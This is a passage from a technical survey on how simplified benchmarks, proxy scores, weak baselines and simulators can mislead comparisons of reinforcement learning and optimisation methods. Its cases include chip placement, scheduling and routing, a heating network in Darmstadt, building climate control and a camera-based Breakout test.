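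| Delay of updates, in time units | Direct execution | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | 13.69 | 13.07 |

The layer almost eliminated tardiness when updates arrived quickly, but made little difference when most of them arrived after the decision was final. With medium delays, invalid decisions fell from about 62 to 49 per run, and the remaining ones came from changes that were not yet visible. Even when the layer did not prevent a failure, it recorded the cause, which could help engineers.

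Despite the paper's title, the experiment involved no reinforcement learning and no factory. It used two hand-written rules, one that picks the job with the earliest due date and one that picks the shortest job. Hoss and Klarmann chose this simple setting to isolate the effect of the layer. The direct version did not check again before committing, even when a warning had already arrived, so much of the gain would be expected from any system with a final check. The study shows that stale data can matter a great deal, but it did not measure how much stale data would change a ranking of learned policies.

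Throughput, the number of jobs completed per unit of time, was practically the same with and without the layer, but tardiness differed by a factor of eleven. A benchmark that scored only throughput would not have shown this difference.

### Scores that stand in for the real goal

A benchmark usually measures a proxy objective that is easier to calculate than what the firm wants, so the wrong method can score best. In the two-job workshop without cleaning, running A first scores better on finishing time because the last job finishes four hours earlier. But if a customer needs B by hour 6 and nobody needs A until the next day, the firm should run B first.

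Researchers have studied this problem most closely in chip placement, where an algorithm decides where to put the components of a circuit. Designers care about the finished chip's speed, power consumption and area. To find these, they have to run the rest of the design process, including routing all the wires, which can take hours. Most placement methods therefore minimise an estimate called half-perimeter wirelength, which a computer can calculate in seconds. It is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle containing each group of connected pins, summed over all groups.

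Wang, Geng and colleagues (*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, 2024) ran six AI placement methods through the whole design process on 20 circuits. Methods with excellent intermediate scores often produced unsatisfactory chips. Chen and Han (*PPAPlace*, 2026) report that all six gave worse final results than the standard placement tool in the open-source design software. The correlation between the wirelength estimate for the large components and the timing of the finished chip was only −0.08.

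Chen and Han then asked how far into the design process a score must be taken to predict the final ranking. They made 20 placements of each of ten circuits and carried all 200 through to the end of the process. They measured final quality by how badly the slowest signal path missed its deadline. A rank correlation of 1 between the early and final scores means that both put the placements in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

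| Score taken | Average rank correlation with final timing | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength estimate after placement | −0.03 | under 0.01 hours |
| Timing estimate after placement | 0.05 | 0.08 hours |
| Timing after the clock network is in place | 0.38 | 0.14 hours |
| Timing after rough routing of the wires | 0.86 | 0.20 hours |
| Final timing after detailed routing | 1 | 3.7 hours |

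With only 20 placements per circuit, the correlation for any single circuit is uncertain, but the difference between the first two rows and the fourth is too large and too consistent to be chance. After rough routing, the correlation was at least 0.78 on every circuit. However, all 200 placements came from a single tool with different settings, so the wirelength estimate might still distinguish a sensible placement from a terrible one.

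The estimate can even fail to predict the length of the actual wires. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compares four variants of one placement method on 20 circuits and finds a rank correlation of −0.47 between the wirelength estimate for the large components and the final wirelength, so variants with lower estimates tended to end up with longer wires. A second estimate, made after a program had also placed the small components, predicted the final wirelength better, but still only moderately well.

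Such proxies can reasonably be defended. *See it to Place it* (2026) points out that the final result also depends on later steps, so a full test doesn't measure placement alone. Many academic benchmark circuits also lack the manufacturing data that a full test needs. Wirelength is still relevant to the finished chip, because long wires slow it down and increase its power consumption. These points justify using wirelength to evaluate placement, but not to claim that the finished chip is better. Scoring placements after rough routing could be a compromise, since that score predicts final timing well and takes about a twentieth of the time.

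### Weak baselines

Even with the right objective, results can mislead if researchers compare the learned policy only with weak alternatives. A policy that chooses at random in the two-job workshop takes 9 hours on average, so one that always runs A first is 22 per cent faster. That improvement is very little evidence of the policy's quality, because anyone who writes down both schedules would also choose A. Comparing an agent with a random policy is a useful way to check that it has learned something. To show that the agent would be useful to a firm, researchers have to compare it with the rules and solvers that firms can already use.

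*RL4CO* (Berto, Hua et al., 2025) presents a library of 27 optimisation tasks and 23 learning methods. For job-shop scheduling, it compares learned policies with dispatching rules by measuring how much longer their schedules are than those found by OR-Tools. The dispatching rules are simple priorities, such as "take the job with the most operations remaining". The best learned policy generated many schedules at random and kept the best one.

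| Jobs × machines | Better of two dispatching rules | Earlier learned policy | Best learned policy | Share that OR-Tools solved to proven optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 29% | 18% | 6% | 100% |
| 10 × 10 | 36% | 22% | 7% | 100% |
| 15 × 15 | 43% | 27% | 11% | 99% |
| 20 × 20 | 46% | 29% | 19% | 4% |

On the largest instances, the best learned policy produced schedules 18 per cent shorter than the better rule's and 19 per cent longer than the solver's. Readers could form opposite impressions of the policy depending on which of these accurate figures a paper reported.

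Learned policies sometimes outperform conventional solvers. In a more flexible version of the problem, where an operation can run on any of several machines, the best learned policy beat OR-Tools by 2.7 per cent with 20 jobs and 10 machines, and by 4.1 per cent with 40 jobs. On very large delivery problems with 10,000 customers, a hybrid of learning and conventional search took about 5 seconds and came within 3 per cent of HGS, a specialised routing solver that needed four hours. A firm that has to replan constantly may well prefer the faster hybrid.

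The result also depends on which solver the learned methods are compared with. For tours of 50 cities, OR-Tools was 1.8 per cent above the optimum, and three learned methods, each producing a single tour without further search, were between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent above it. All three learned methods beat OR-Tools, but none beats Concorde, a solver designed for this problem, because Concorde finds the optimum.

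A strong solver can also become a poor reference when the problem changes. *Edge-aware Decoding for Neural Asymmetric Routing* (2026) measures results against the solver LKH. With 500 customers, a version of MatNet produced routes 92 per cent longer than LKH's. But a long run of another solver, HGS, found routes 8 per cent shorter than LKH's, which makes MatNet's routes 109 per cent longer than those HGS found. With 1,000 customers, HGS was 19 per cent better than LKH.

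Speed comparisons need similar care. Berto and colleagues explain that researchers usually run learned methods on many instances at once on graphics cards, and conventional solvers on ordinary processors. They normally compare learned methods with each other and leave fuller comparisons with conventional solvers to future work. For a depot with one set of orders each morning, the relevant measure is the time to solve one instance, not a thousand at once.

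Berto and colleagues' tests outside the training distribution show another way a ranking can mislead. They trained the method POMO on random delivery problems with 50 customers and tested it on seven sets from a public library. Its routes were 3 per cent longer than the best known ones on the easiest set and 17 per cent longer on the hardest. Training on six kinds of routing problem helped on five sets but made almost no difference on the hardest. Training on a wider mix of customer locations helped on four sets but raised the gap on the hardest from 17 to 24 per cent. Varied training therefore does not always bring the benefit that Bonnet and colleagues found in their chip-design test.

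The differences between methods also changed with problem size. POMO and a related method, Sym-NCO, did well on problems of the size they had trained on, but tended to generalise worse to other sizes than variants of an older, simpler method. Berto and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the training size. If a firm with 200 customers chose a method using a leaderboard with only 50-customer problems, it would probably choose from the wrong group.

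### The case for simple tasks

Despite these losses, researchers don't need to simulate everything. A simple task isolates the combinatorial core of a problem, the part that is hard because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. If an algorithm does badly on such a task, researchers know that the cause is the search for a good order and not a faulty sensor or a poor model of operators' breaks.

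Simple tasks are also easy to share. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) write in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* that academic groups generally have limited access to industrial data and applications. A company may not want to publish its orders, customers or machine failures, but anyone can generate random jobs. Other researchers can then repeat the experiment and find mistakes in it.

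The third advantage is that simple tasks often have known optima. OR-Tools proved that its schedules were optimal for all the job-shop instances with 10 jobs and 10 machines, so the best learned policy's 7 per cent gap measures how much it could improve. The optimum is seldom known for detailed factory simulations.

These are good reasons to use simple tasks for research on algorithms, but they do not justify conclusions about a factory. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) repeats a recommendation to limit claims to the problem instances tested and to be especially cautious about other classes of problem. The argument about the combinatorial core also depends on the omitted details being separate from the core. This is often true of a faulty sensor, but not of the cleaning time in the two-job workshop, which changes which order is best.

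### Two suites with industrial origins

Two benchmarks try to keep more of the difficulty of industrial problems. Hein and colleagues, several of them at the engineering company Siemens, built the Industrial Benchmark from features they had met while working on systems such as gas and wind turbines. They state that it is meant to be similarly hard to real systems but does not approximate any of them. Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues (2023) based *ContainerGym* on one waste-sorting plant.

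| | Industrial Benchmark | ContainerGym |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | experience with several kinds of industrial system | one waste-sorting plant |
| Equations | invented to produce typical difficulties | a simplified model of the plant, with parameters estimated from its data |
| Actions | continuous changes to three controls | empty one container, or do nothing |
| Hidden information | the agent sees 6 of the 20 values that make up the state | none in the model |
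| Main conflict | operating cost against wear | waiting for a container to fill against the risk of overflow |

In the Industrial Benchmark, the agent adjusts three controls called velocity, gain and shift, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward is −consumption − 3 × fatigue, where fatigue represents wear. Raising the velocity from 50 to 60 increases the operating cost by 49 per cent. At a gain of 50, it also reduces the basic level of fatigue by 18 per cent. The effect on cost appears in the consumption five to nine steps later, mixed with noise. Fatigue can also start to amplify itself and rise sharply.

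These difficulties are realistic, but the equations behind them are artificial. The penalty for the third control, for example, has a shape borrowed from quantum physics, chosen so that the best policy has to keep moving. Hein and colleagues did not claim to simulate the physics of any machine, but later users sometimes describe the benchmark as if it did. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a combination of conventional control and learning on the benchmark, calls it a "physics-based simulation" and a solid analogue for many industrial applications.

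One of their most useful proposals for using the benchmark is to give the agent a fixed record of past operation, for example 10,000 steps, and ask it to find a better policy without experimenting. They consider this situation common in industry, where operators restrict exploration to avoid damage. In a more realistic variant, the record comes from a cautious policy that has visited only a small part of the possible states.

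ContainerGym is easier to trace to a specific plant. Material flows into containers at irregular rates, and a few expensive processing units turn it into products. Each container has an ideal volume at which to empty it. If all the units are busy when a container reaches that volume, it keeps filling, and an overflow stops the plant until people intervene. Pendyala and colleagues list their simplifications. They model one type of processing unit instead of two, and leave out periods when the plant is idle, some short delays and the energy needed to return surplus material to its container.

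They trained three standard algorithms, with 15 seeds each, on eight versions of the task. With 11 containers, two processing units and a decision every two minutes, the best DQN agent scored 72 and the best PPO agent scored 54. But the median DQN agent scored only 24, against 50 for PPO. A firm should therefore prefer PPO if it can train only one agent, but might choose DQN if it can train 15 and test them safely. Each of these runs used five million steps, or 19 years of plant operation.

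Pendyala and colleagues also included a control experiment with as many processing units as containers. The best policy is then obvious, since each container can be emptied when it reaches its ideal volume, but none of the algorithms learned it. A simple rule that empties a container when it comes within one unit of its ideal volume came much closer, and about 90 per cent of its positive rewards were at least 0.75 out of 1. With 11 containers, the rule emptied a container in 17 per cent of steps, while PPO did so in more than 30 per cent, often too early. The comparison covers the reward for each emptying, not the total over an episode, but it still provides a baseline that a random policy could not.

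ContainerGym is more closely based on a plant than the Industrial Benchmark, so it is a better guide to that plant, provided that the omitted details do not matter. Pendyala and colleagues call their simplifications mild, but they do not test whether adding a second type of processing unit or idle periods would change the algorithms' ranking. The Industrial Benchmark cannot be tested in this way because there is no plant to compare it with.

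### When a simplification is harmless

When a benchmark is meant to compare methods, a simplification is harmless as long as it preserves their ranking, even if the scores themselves are wrong. If method X beats method Y on the simplified task by more than chance would explain, X should also beat Y on the full problem. In the two-job workshop, the simplification preserves the ranking when cleaning takes one hour but not when it takes five. In chip placement, scoring by timing after rough routing nearly preserves the ranking, but scoring by estimated wirelength does not.

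How much a simplification matters depends on which methods one compares. RRNCO clearly beats POMO on the road benchmark with or without time windows, but leaving them out reverses the result between RRNCO and OR-Tools. The test should therefore include the solver or rule that a firm would otherwise use. A simplification that was harmless for earlier algorithms may also become harmful when a new one exploits it, for example by relying on perfectly accurate observations.

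If a simplified task ranks methods in the same order as the industrial problem, that is enough to choose between them. Deciding whether to install the best one also depends on how large the improvement is, which the simplified task can exaggerate without changing the order.

Researchers can test the effect of many omissions without access to a plant by adding one missing feature to the simulator, retraining the methods with the same care as before and checking whether their ranking changes. This takes a lot of computing but is feasible. At an average of 3.7 hours each, Chen and Han's 200 placements amount to about 740 hours of computing, or a month on one machine. Comparing schedulers in the real factory matters most to its owner but is hardest to do, because a factory cannot run the same week 200 times with different schedulers.

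## How simulated deployment difficulties compare with a real plant

Most researchers cannot experiment in a working factory, but they can add some of its difficulties to a simulator. They can make the sensors unreliable or the controls slow in standard tasks, or model a particular application, such as a dam or a power network. Both approaches depend on the designers' idea of what goes wrong in practice. A trial in a research factory in Darmstadt allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers tested a learned controller both in a simulator and in the plant the simulator represents.

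### Nine difficulties of real systems

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) list nine challenges that they and their collaborators met when applying reinforcement learning to real systems. The table gives examples of what each could mean in a heating plant.

| Challenge | Example in a heating plant |
|---|---|
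| Learning from few samples | one plant produces one stream of data, and bad experiments cost money |
| Delays | hot water takes minutes to reach the next sensor |
| Many states and actions | dozens of sensors, pumps and valves |
| Constraints | the water must never get too hot |
| Hidden or changing conditions | deposits build up inside the pipes |
| Several or unclear objectives | low cost, reliable heat and little wear |
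| Decisions in real time | the controller must answer before the next control step |
| Learning from records | the only data come from the old controller |
| Explainability | operators want to know why a boiler has switched off |

Without a delay, the agent sees the state sₜ and its action aₜ takes effect at once. With an action delay of n steps, the system carries out aₜ₋ₙ, the action chosen n steps earlier, and the reward is r(sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ). With an observation delay of n steps, the action takes effect at once but the agent sees only sₜ₋ₙ. In both cases, the latest observation is not enough to predict what will happen next, because that also depends on recent actions. The agent can in principle make up for this if its input includes its last n actions.

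Dulac-Arnold and colleagues model constraints with a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises the return R(π) of its policy π subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every constraint k. Cₖ(π) is the total cost the policy incurs under constraint k, and Vₖ is the highest cost allowed. In one of their tasks, an agent swings up a pole on a moving cart and balances it. The cart must stay within a section of track and below a maximum acceleration, and the pole must not turn too fast when nearly upright. A penalty in the reward is weaker than a constraint because an agent can accept the penalty if breaking the rule gains it enough reward elsewhere.

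Their Real-World RL suite uses wrappers, layers of software between the agent and the simulator, to add these difficulties to tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. A delay wrapper, for example, holds each action in a queue for n steps before passing it on. In *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020), two of the designers explain that a user can add a delay with one extra argument when loading a task. The suite supports eight of the nine challenges and omits explainability, which the two designers consider too abstract to define easily.

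### Small difficulties in combination

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG and DMPO, which were among the best algorithms on these tasks at the time. They used five seeds and 30,000 episodes on each of four tasks: the pole on the cart, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

The first experiments added the difficulties one at a time. Delays in actions or observations quickly reduced performance. Delays in the reward did little harm until they reached about 100 steps, except in the humanoid task. Adding irrelevant random numbers to the observation hardly affected the final result. Sensors that briefly froze at their last value did less damage than sensors that dropped out, although the agent lost the same information in both cases.

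One experiment resembles the move from a simulator to a plant. The team trained D4PG policies on the normal tasks, then changed a physical property, such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely.

The team then combined the difficulties at three levels. The easy level delays actions and observations by three steps each and rewards by ten. It also adds slight noise, occasional sensor faults, ten irrelevant inputs and, in three of the tasks, small changes to the body or the pole. The table shows average scores for D4PG and DMPO, out of a possible 1,000:

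| Task | Nothing added | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 / 859 | 482 / 464 | 175 / 156 | 108 / 138 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 / 978 | 514 / 474 | 75 / 65 | 60 / 63 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 / 998 | 788 / 568 | 268 / 180 | 281 / 145 |
| Humanoid | 934 / 788 | 103 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

At the easy level, each difficulty alone left performance close to the best possible, but together they reduced D4PG's score by 21 to 89 per cent. Small losses can add up to a large one even if the difficulties don't interact. If nine difficulties each reduced the score by 5 per cent and the losses multiplied, the agent would keep 63 per cent of its score. Some difficulties also reinforce each other. With three steps of observation delay and three of action delay, six steps pass between an event and the agent's response to it, which may be too late for a humanoid that is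 starting to fall.

These results are from 2020, for algorithms not specifically designed to handle delays or faulty sensors, so they do not show how well current methods would cope. The designers chose the settings for each level by testing how much the algorithms could tolerate, not by measuring delays and faults in factories, so the levels do not describe any particular plant. An engineer who knows the delay in a real system can enter it, but still has to find out whether a result for a simulated walker also holds for a boiler. The combined levels also leave out constraints and conflicting objectives, which matter in most plants.

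### Six applications in Gym4ReaL

Salaorni and colleagues point out that suites like this imitate the difficulties of real problems without modelling the problems themselves. Their own suite, Gym4ReaL, starts from six applications. They compared standard learning algorithms with simple policies in each:

| Environment | What the agent decides | Simple policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | how much water to release each day | random, average or maximum release; moving average of past demand | PPO earned more and avoided overflows better |
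| Elevator | go up, go down or open the doors | random; longest queue first; shortest queue first | Q-learning and SARSA, two classic algorithms, cut waiting times |
| Microgrid | how much a home battery stores or supplies | random; never use the battery; use it first; half and half | PPO made more profit, but its results varied widely |
| Robot feeder | where to grip an object, and which to pick next | one fixed grip; random order | PPO did better at both |
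| Currency trading | bet on the euro, bet against it or stay out | hold one position all day | PPO and DQN did not consistently win, but their daily results varied less |
| Water network | which pumps to run | random; one pump always on; the network's default rules | DQN supplied water more reliably |

Most of the simple policies are weak. None of the four dam policies considers the water level, so PPO, which observes it, unsurprisingly avoids overflows better. Salaorni and colleagues note that researchers can reconstruct the operators' actual decisions from the dam data, which cover Lake Como from 1946 to 2010. Comparing PPO with those decisions would be a much harder test, but the published comparison omits them. The microgrid policies ignore electricity prices. The water network has the most realistic baseline because its default rules respond to tank levels, and DQN beat them in simulation.

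Salaorni and colleagues also list the properties of each environment:

| Environment | Continuous states | Continuous actions | Partly observable | Partly uncontrollable | Non-stationary | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | yes | yes | | yes | | |
| Elevator | | | | yes | | |
| Microgrid | yes | yes | | yes | | |
| Robot feeder | yes | yes | | | | yes |
| Currency trading | yes | | yes | yes | yes | |
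| Water network | yes | | | yes | | |

"Partly uncontrollable" means some of what the agent observes, such as rainfall or prices, changes regardless of its actions. Twenty of the 36 cells are empty. The most important gaps are in the columns for partial observability and non-stationarity, where only currency trading has an entry. Salaorni and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for being fully observable and stationary, but by their own classification five of their six environments are both. The table has no column for delays or safety limits.

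Some of these classifications are debatable. One could reasonably call the microgrid task partially observable, because the agent sees the previous hour's electricity demand instead of the current value and does not see the battery's state of health. Salaorni and colleagues state that good results in the suite do not guarantee good results in deployment.

### A heating network in Darmstadt

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes a trial on the high-temperature heating network of the ETA Research Factory, a real plant built for experiments at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a boiler produces only heat. A well-insulated tank, the active storage, can save heat for later. A second tank, the buffer, separates the heat producers from the consumers.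 The water at the top of the buffer should be at 70°C during production and at 55°C when the network supplies only the building. The weather hardly affects this network, so the researchers could test different controllers under the same conditions.

Every three minutes, a PPO agent chose one of three settings for each of the four devices, giving 81 possible combinations. The boiler and the two power units could be off or run at one of two temperatures, and the active storage could charge, discharge or do nothing. An action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, kept each power unit running for at least three hours once it had started. The plant's existing software still operated the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer left the permitted range, the usual rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range.

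The agent observed the tank temperatures, the current heat and electricity demand, energy prices and the state of each device, but it had no forecasts. The reward combined the costs of gas, electricity and maintenance with penalties for wrong temperatures, frequent starts and short running times.

The agent learned in a physical simulation that the researchers had fitted to measurements from the plant. Over two days, the simulated totals were within 6 per cent of the measured ones for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. This was an improvement on an earlier version, for which *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, reported errors of 13.3 and 11.6 per cent over 24 hours. But several fitted values were at the edge of the range the researchers had allowed, which suggests that the model or the measurements still contained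 errors.

The table compares 90 simulated days with three days in the plant:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | PPO, simulated | Rules, plant | PPO, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average running time of power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
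| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,345 for PPO against −1,839 for the rules | | −297 for PPO against −95 for the rules | |

In simulation, PPO reduced operating costs by 18 per cent. In the plant, its costs were almost 4 per cent higher than those of the rules, and the temperature shortfall was about three times as large. PPO kept a small advantage only in CO₂ emissions. In simulation, it started the power units much more often than the rules did and performed worse on running time, but the gap in running time nearly disappeared in the plant.

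The reward totals cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare. PPO's average reward fell from about −15 a day in simulation to −99 in the plant. The rule-based controller's average also fell, from −20 to −32. Some of the decline may therefore come from conditions or simulator errors that affected both controllers, but PPO's average fell far more.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

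The researchers observed the same odd behaviour in the simulator and the plant. The agent used the active storage constantly, often switching between charging and discharging, and never ran the second power unit. This helped keep temperatures stable but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices.

They suggest three related causes. Without forecasts, the agent could not anticipate favourable prices. The weights in the reward may have given it too little incentive to reduce costs over longer periods. The discount factor may also have made future savings count for too little. This last effect can be large, because a day contains 480 three-minute steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a saving one day later would count for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, compared with 62 per cent at 0.999.

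These causes may explain why the agent did not achieve more, but they applied in both simulation and the plant, so they do not explain why it won in the first and lost in the second. The researchers point to the simulator to explain the difference. A simulator can get energy totals right and temperatures wrong, because errors at different times can cancel out in the totals, and PPO's clearest failure was in temperature. Lademann and colleagues had also checked the earlier version of the simulator against the plant under conventional control, which provides little evidence about how well it models a storage tank that keeps switching between charging and discharging.

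The starting conditions are another possible reason. In simulation, both controllers began in the same state. In the plant, the researchers could set the heat demand and the production mode, but not the starting temperatures in the tanks. A controller that starts with hot tanks has heat that it did not have to produce. This makes little difference over 90 days, but it could affect the result over three. The researchers express their main measures per unit of energy or as averages to make the runs more comparable, but this may not remove the whole effect.

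One could test these explanations by running the simulator for the same three days from the recorded starting temperatures. If PPO lost in that simulation, the difference would be due mainly to the conditions; if it still won, the simulated physics would be the more likely cause. The data record, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, contains results from both the simulator and the plant, which should make this check easier.

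Three days of testing cannot cover a full week of demand, and the published comparison gives one result per controller with no estimate of variation. The 0.3-cent difference in cost could easily be due to chance or to the starting state. The larger temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, though it too comes from one short run. The trial shows that a simulator can reproduce energy use to within 6 per cent and still fail to predict which controller will do better in a short test. It is too limited to show that reinforcement learning is generally worse than rules at controlling heating networks.

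### Learned control in real buildings

Other learned controllers have done well outside simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes how Silvestri and colleagues trained an SAC agent in a much simpler model, fitted to measured data. Over a two-month cooling season in the real building, the agent controlled the temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Training therefore doesn't always require a detailed simulator. A simple model may be enough if it represents the few effects that matter for control, although this study doesn't show which effects those were.

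In simulation, Silvestri's team had compared the agent with an ideal form of model predictive control, which uses a model to plan ahead and revises the plan at every step. The agent controlled temperature equally well but used 29 per cent more energy. Because this comparison did not include the rules, the study does not show whether the simulator would have ranked the agent and the rules correctly.

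*Building2Building* cites a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that policies trained in calibrated EnergyPlus simulations can be deployed directly in real buildings. Being able to deploy a policy does not show whether a simulator predicts its advantage over other controllers.

Researchers can also work without a simulator. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, reports live experiments at two sites, with energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the sites as a university cooling plant and a mixed-use commercial building. The agent learned offline because exploration in a live building is expensive and unsafe.

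The survey classifies these results as two field experiments, not as evidence of broad, lasting use. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may have used predictive control. The data centres are therefore uncertain evidence that reinforcement learning works in industry.

Comparing a learned controller with predictive control can also show how much effort the learned one takes to install. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), each kind of controller ran for a month in an occupied house. The learned controller took less engineering effort but had problems with its starting settings and with differences between its model and the house. A simulated benchmark that scores only energy and comfort would not show this difference in effort.

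*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than a hundred field studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. According to *Building2Building*, the review found inconsistent savings and limited reporting of what it cost to integrate the controllers. Because the review covers predictive control as well as reinforcement learning, its findings can't be treated as a success rate for learned policies.

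### When field trials exaggerate savings

Even a correctly measured saving in a real building can be misleading if the controller runs only part of the building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows that if a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heating has to supply more heat. Of the 80 commercial-building papers in the review, only 34 controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for this effect when reporting savings.

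Khabbazi and Kircher calculate the error for a building with a controlled zone and an uncontrolled one. When energy prices are the same in both zones and change only slowly, it is

overestimate / true saving = α₁₂ / α₁₀

where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the two zones and α₁₀ how easily it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. If heat passes between the zones twice as easily, the overestimate is twice the true saving, so the reported saving is three times too large. If the controlled zone has no outside wall, α₁₀ is zero and the whole reported saving is an illusion.

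In a simulation of five cold days in Indiana, advanced control of a quarter of a building reduced that part's heating cost from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18 per cent. But the cost for the rest rose from $30.49 to $31.70, so the building as a whole saved only 62 cents, or 1.5 per cent.

The error is not this large in every small trial, because its size depends on the walls and on how the controller changes the temperature. But an uncorrected trial can favour the new controller even when every meter is accurate. A field result is useful for checking a simulator only if both measure the same thing, such as the energy use of the whole building.

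### Breakout through a camera

Some physical tests can be run without a factory. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from parts that cost less than $400, not counting the computers. One computer runs the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The agent runs on a second computer, which receives images of the screen from a camera and sends key presses through a small circuit board. The game sends the score through a separate cable, so the agent doesn't have to read it from the image.

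Zhou and colleagues compared three versions. In the ordinary simulation, the agent receives perfect images and the game waits for each decision. In the second version, the images come from the camera, but the game still waits. In the third, the game runs continuously at 60 frames per second and each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists. The team trained one DQN agent in each version for 10 million steps. The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player:

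| Version | Training time | Agent trained in this version | Agent trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera, game waits | 8.2 days | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Camera and key presses, game runs on | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The simulation-trained agent played far better than a human in the simulator but almost at random through the camera. It had already failed in the second version, where the game still waited for it, so the camera images alone were enough to make it fail. The images were slightly blurred, darker and distorted, with somewhat different colours, which would not stop a human from playing.

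The agents trained on the physical equipment did much better, so DQN could learn under these conditions. Training on deliberately varied images might have helped the simulation-trained agent. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe this general approach, domain randomisation, which trains an agent on many altered versions of a task. The large gap was measured with an agent that had no such training.

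Each score is the average of 100 test games played by a single trained agent. Training with another seed might change the difference between 0.65 and 0.49, but it would matter little for the drop from 11.6 to nearly 0.

### The time and equipment physical tests need

Physical tests can reveal problems that a simulator's designers did not think to include. The Real-World RL suite can add random noise to a sensor, but someone has to suspect that a lens will distort the picture before they can simulate that distortion. Physical tests also exercise the sensors, software and equipment together. In an occupied building or a working plant, they can show whether people accept the controller. The researchers in Darmstadt warn that operators may distrust an agent whose behaviour differs so much from the familiar rules.

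The main disadvantage of experiments on real equipment is the time they take. On Zhou's platform, comparing two algorithms would take 191 days with five seeds each and more than ten years with 100 seeds each. The platform is cheap enough to copy, so ten sets running in parallel could finish the smaller comparison in 19 days, but a factory owner can't copy a heating network in the same way.

A reliable comparison in Darmstadt would take months even without any training in the plant. If operating costs typically varied by 0.3 cents between three-day runs, as much as the difference the researchers observed, they would need about 16 runs per controller to detect a true difference of that size, by the same formula as for seeds. Testing two controllers would take 96 days of plant time. Equipment would age during the tests, and the tanks would start each run at different temperatures unless the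 researchers waited for them to reach the same state.

Physical tests are also hard to extend to many kinds of problem. A physical version of Jumanji's 22 tasks would need vans, warehouses and packing equipment as well as games and puzzles. Each industrial installation would need its own safety system and a well-tuned conventional controller for comparison. Cheap platforms avoid much of this by using harmless tasks, but a result on Breakout is little evidence of how a boiler responds to control.

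Researchers can still use a few physical runs to check how a simulator ranks controllers. The Darmstadt data record covers reinforcement learning, model predictive control and a market-based method in which parts of the system bid for energy. With the rule-based controller, that makes four controllers and six pairs to compare. If the simulator ranked most pairs in the wrong order, its results would be a poor basis for choosing a controller for that plant. Getting all six right would give engineers better reason to rely on it for similar controllers there, but they would still need new evidence for a different plant.

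## How an average score can hide missing tasks

Researchers usually combine an algorithm's scores on the tasks in a suite into an average. This average doesn't show how the algorithm performs on problems outside the suite, and a different way of averaging the same results can put a different algorithm first. A higher average therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better algorithm, though readers tend to assume it does.

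### Four choices behind one number

For a suite of n tasks, an algorithm's average score is

Y = q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ + … + qₙzₙ

where zⱼ is its normalised score on task j, qⱼ is the weight of that task, and the weights add up to 1. Normalisation puts scores in different units, such as distance driven and share of cubes solved, on a common scale:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − aⱼ) / (bⱼ − aⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the raw score. The low reference aⱼ is often the score of random play, and the high reference bⱼ may come from a human player or another algorithm. Someone has to choose the tasks, the weights and the reference scores, and decide whether to use a mean.

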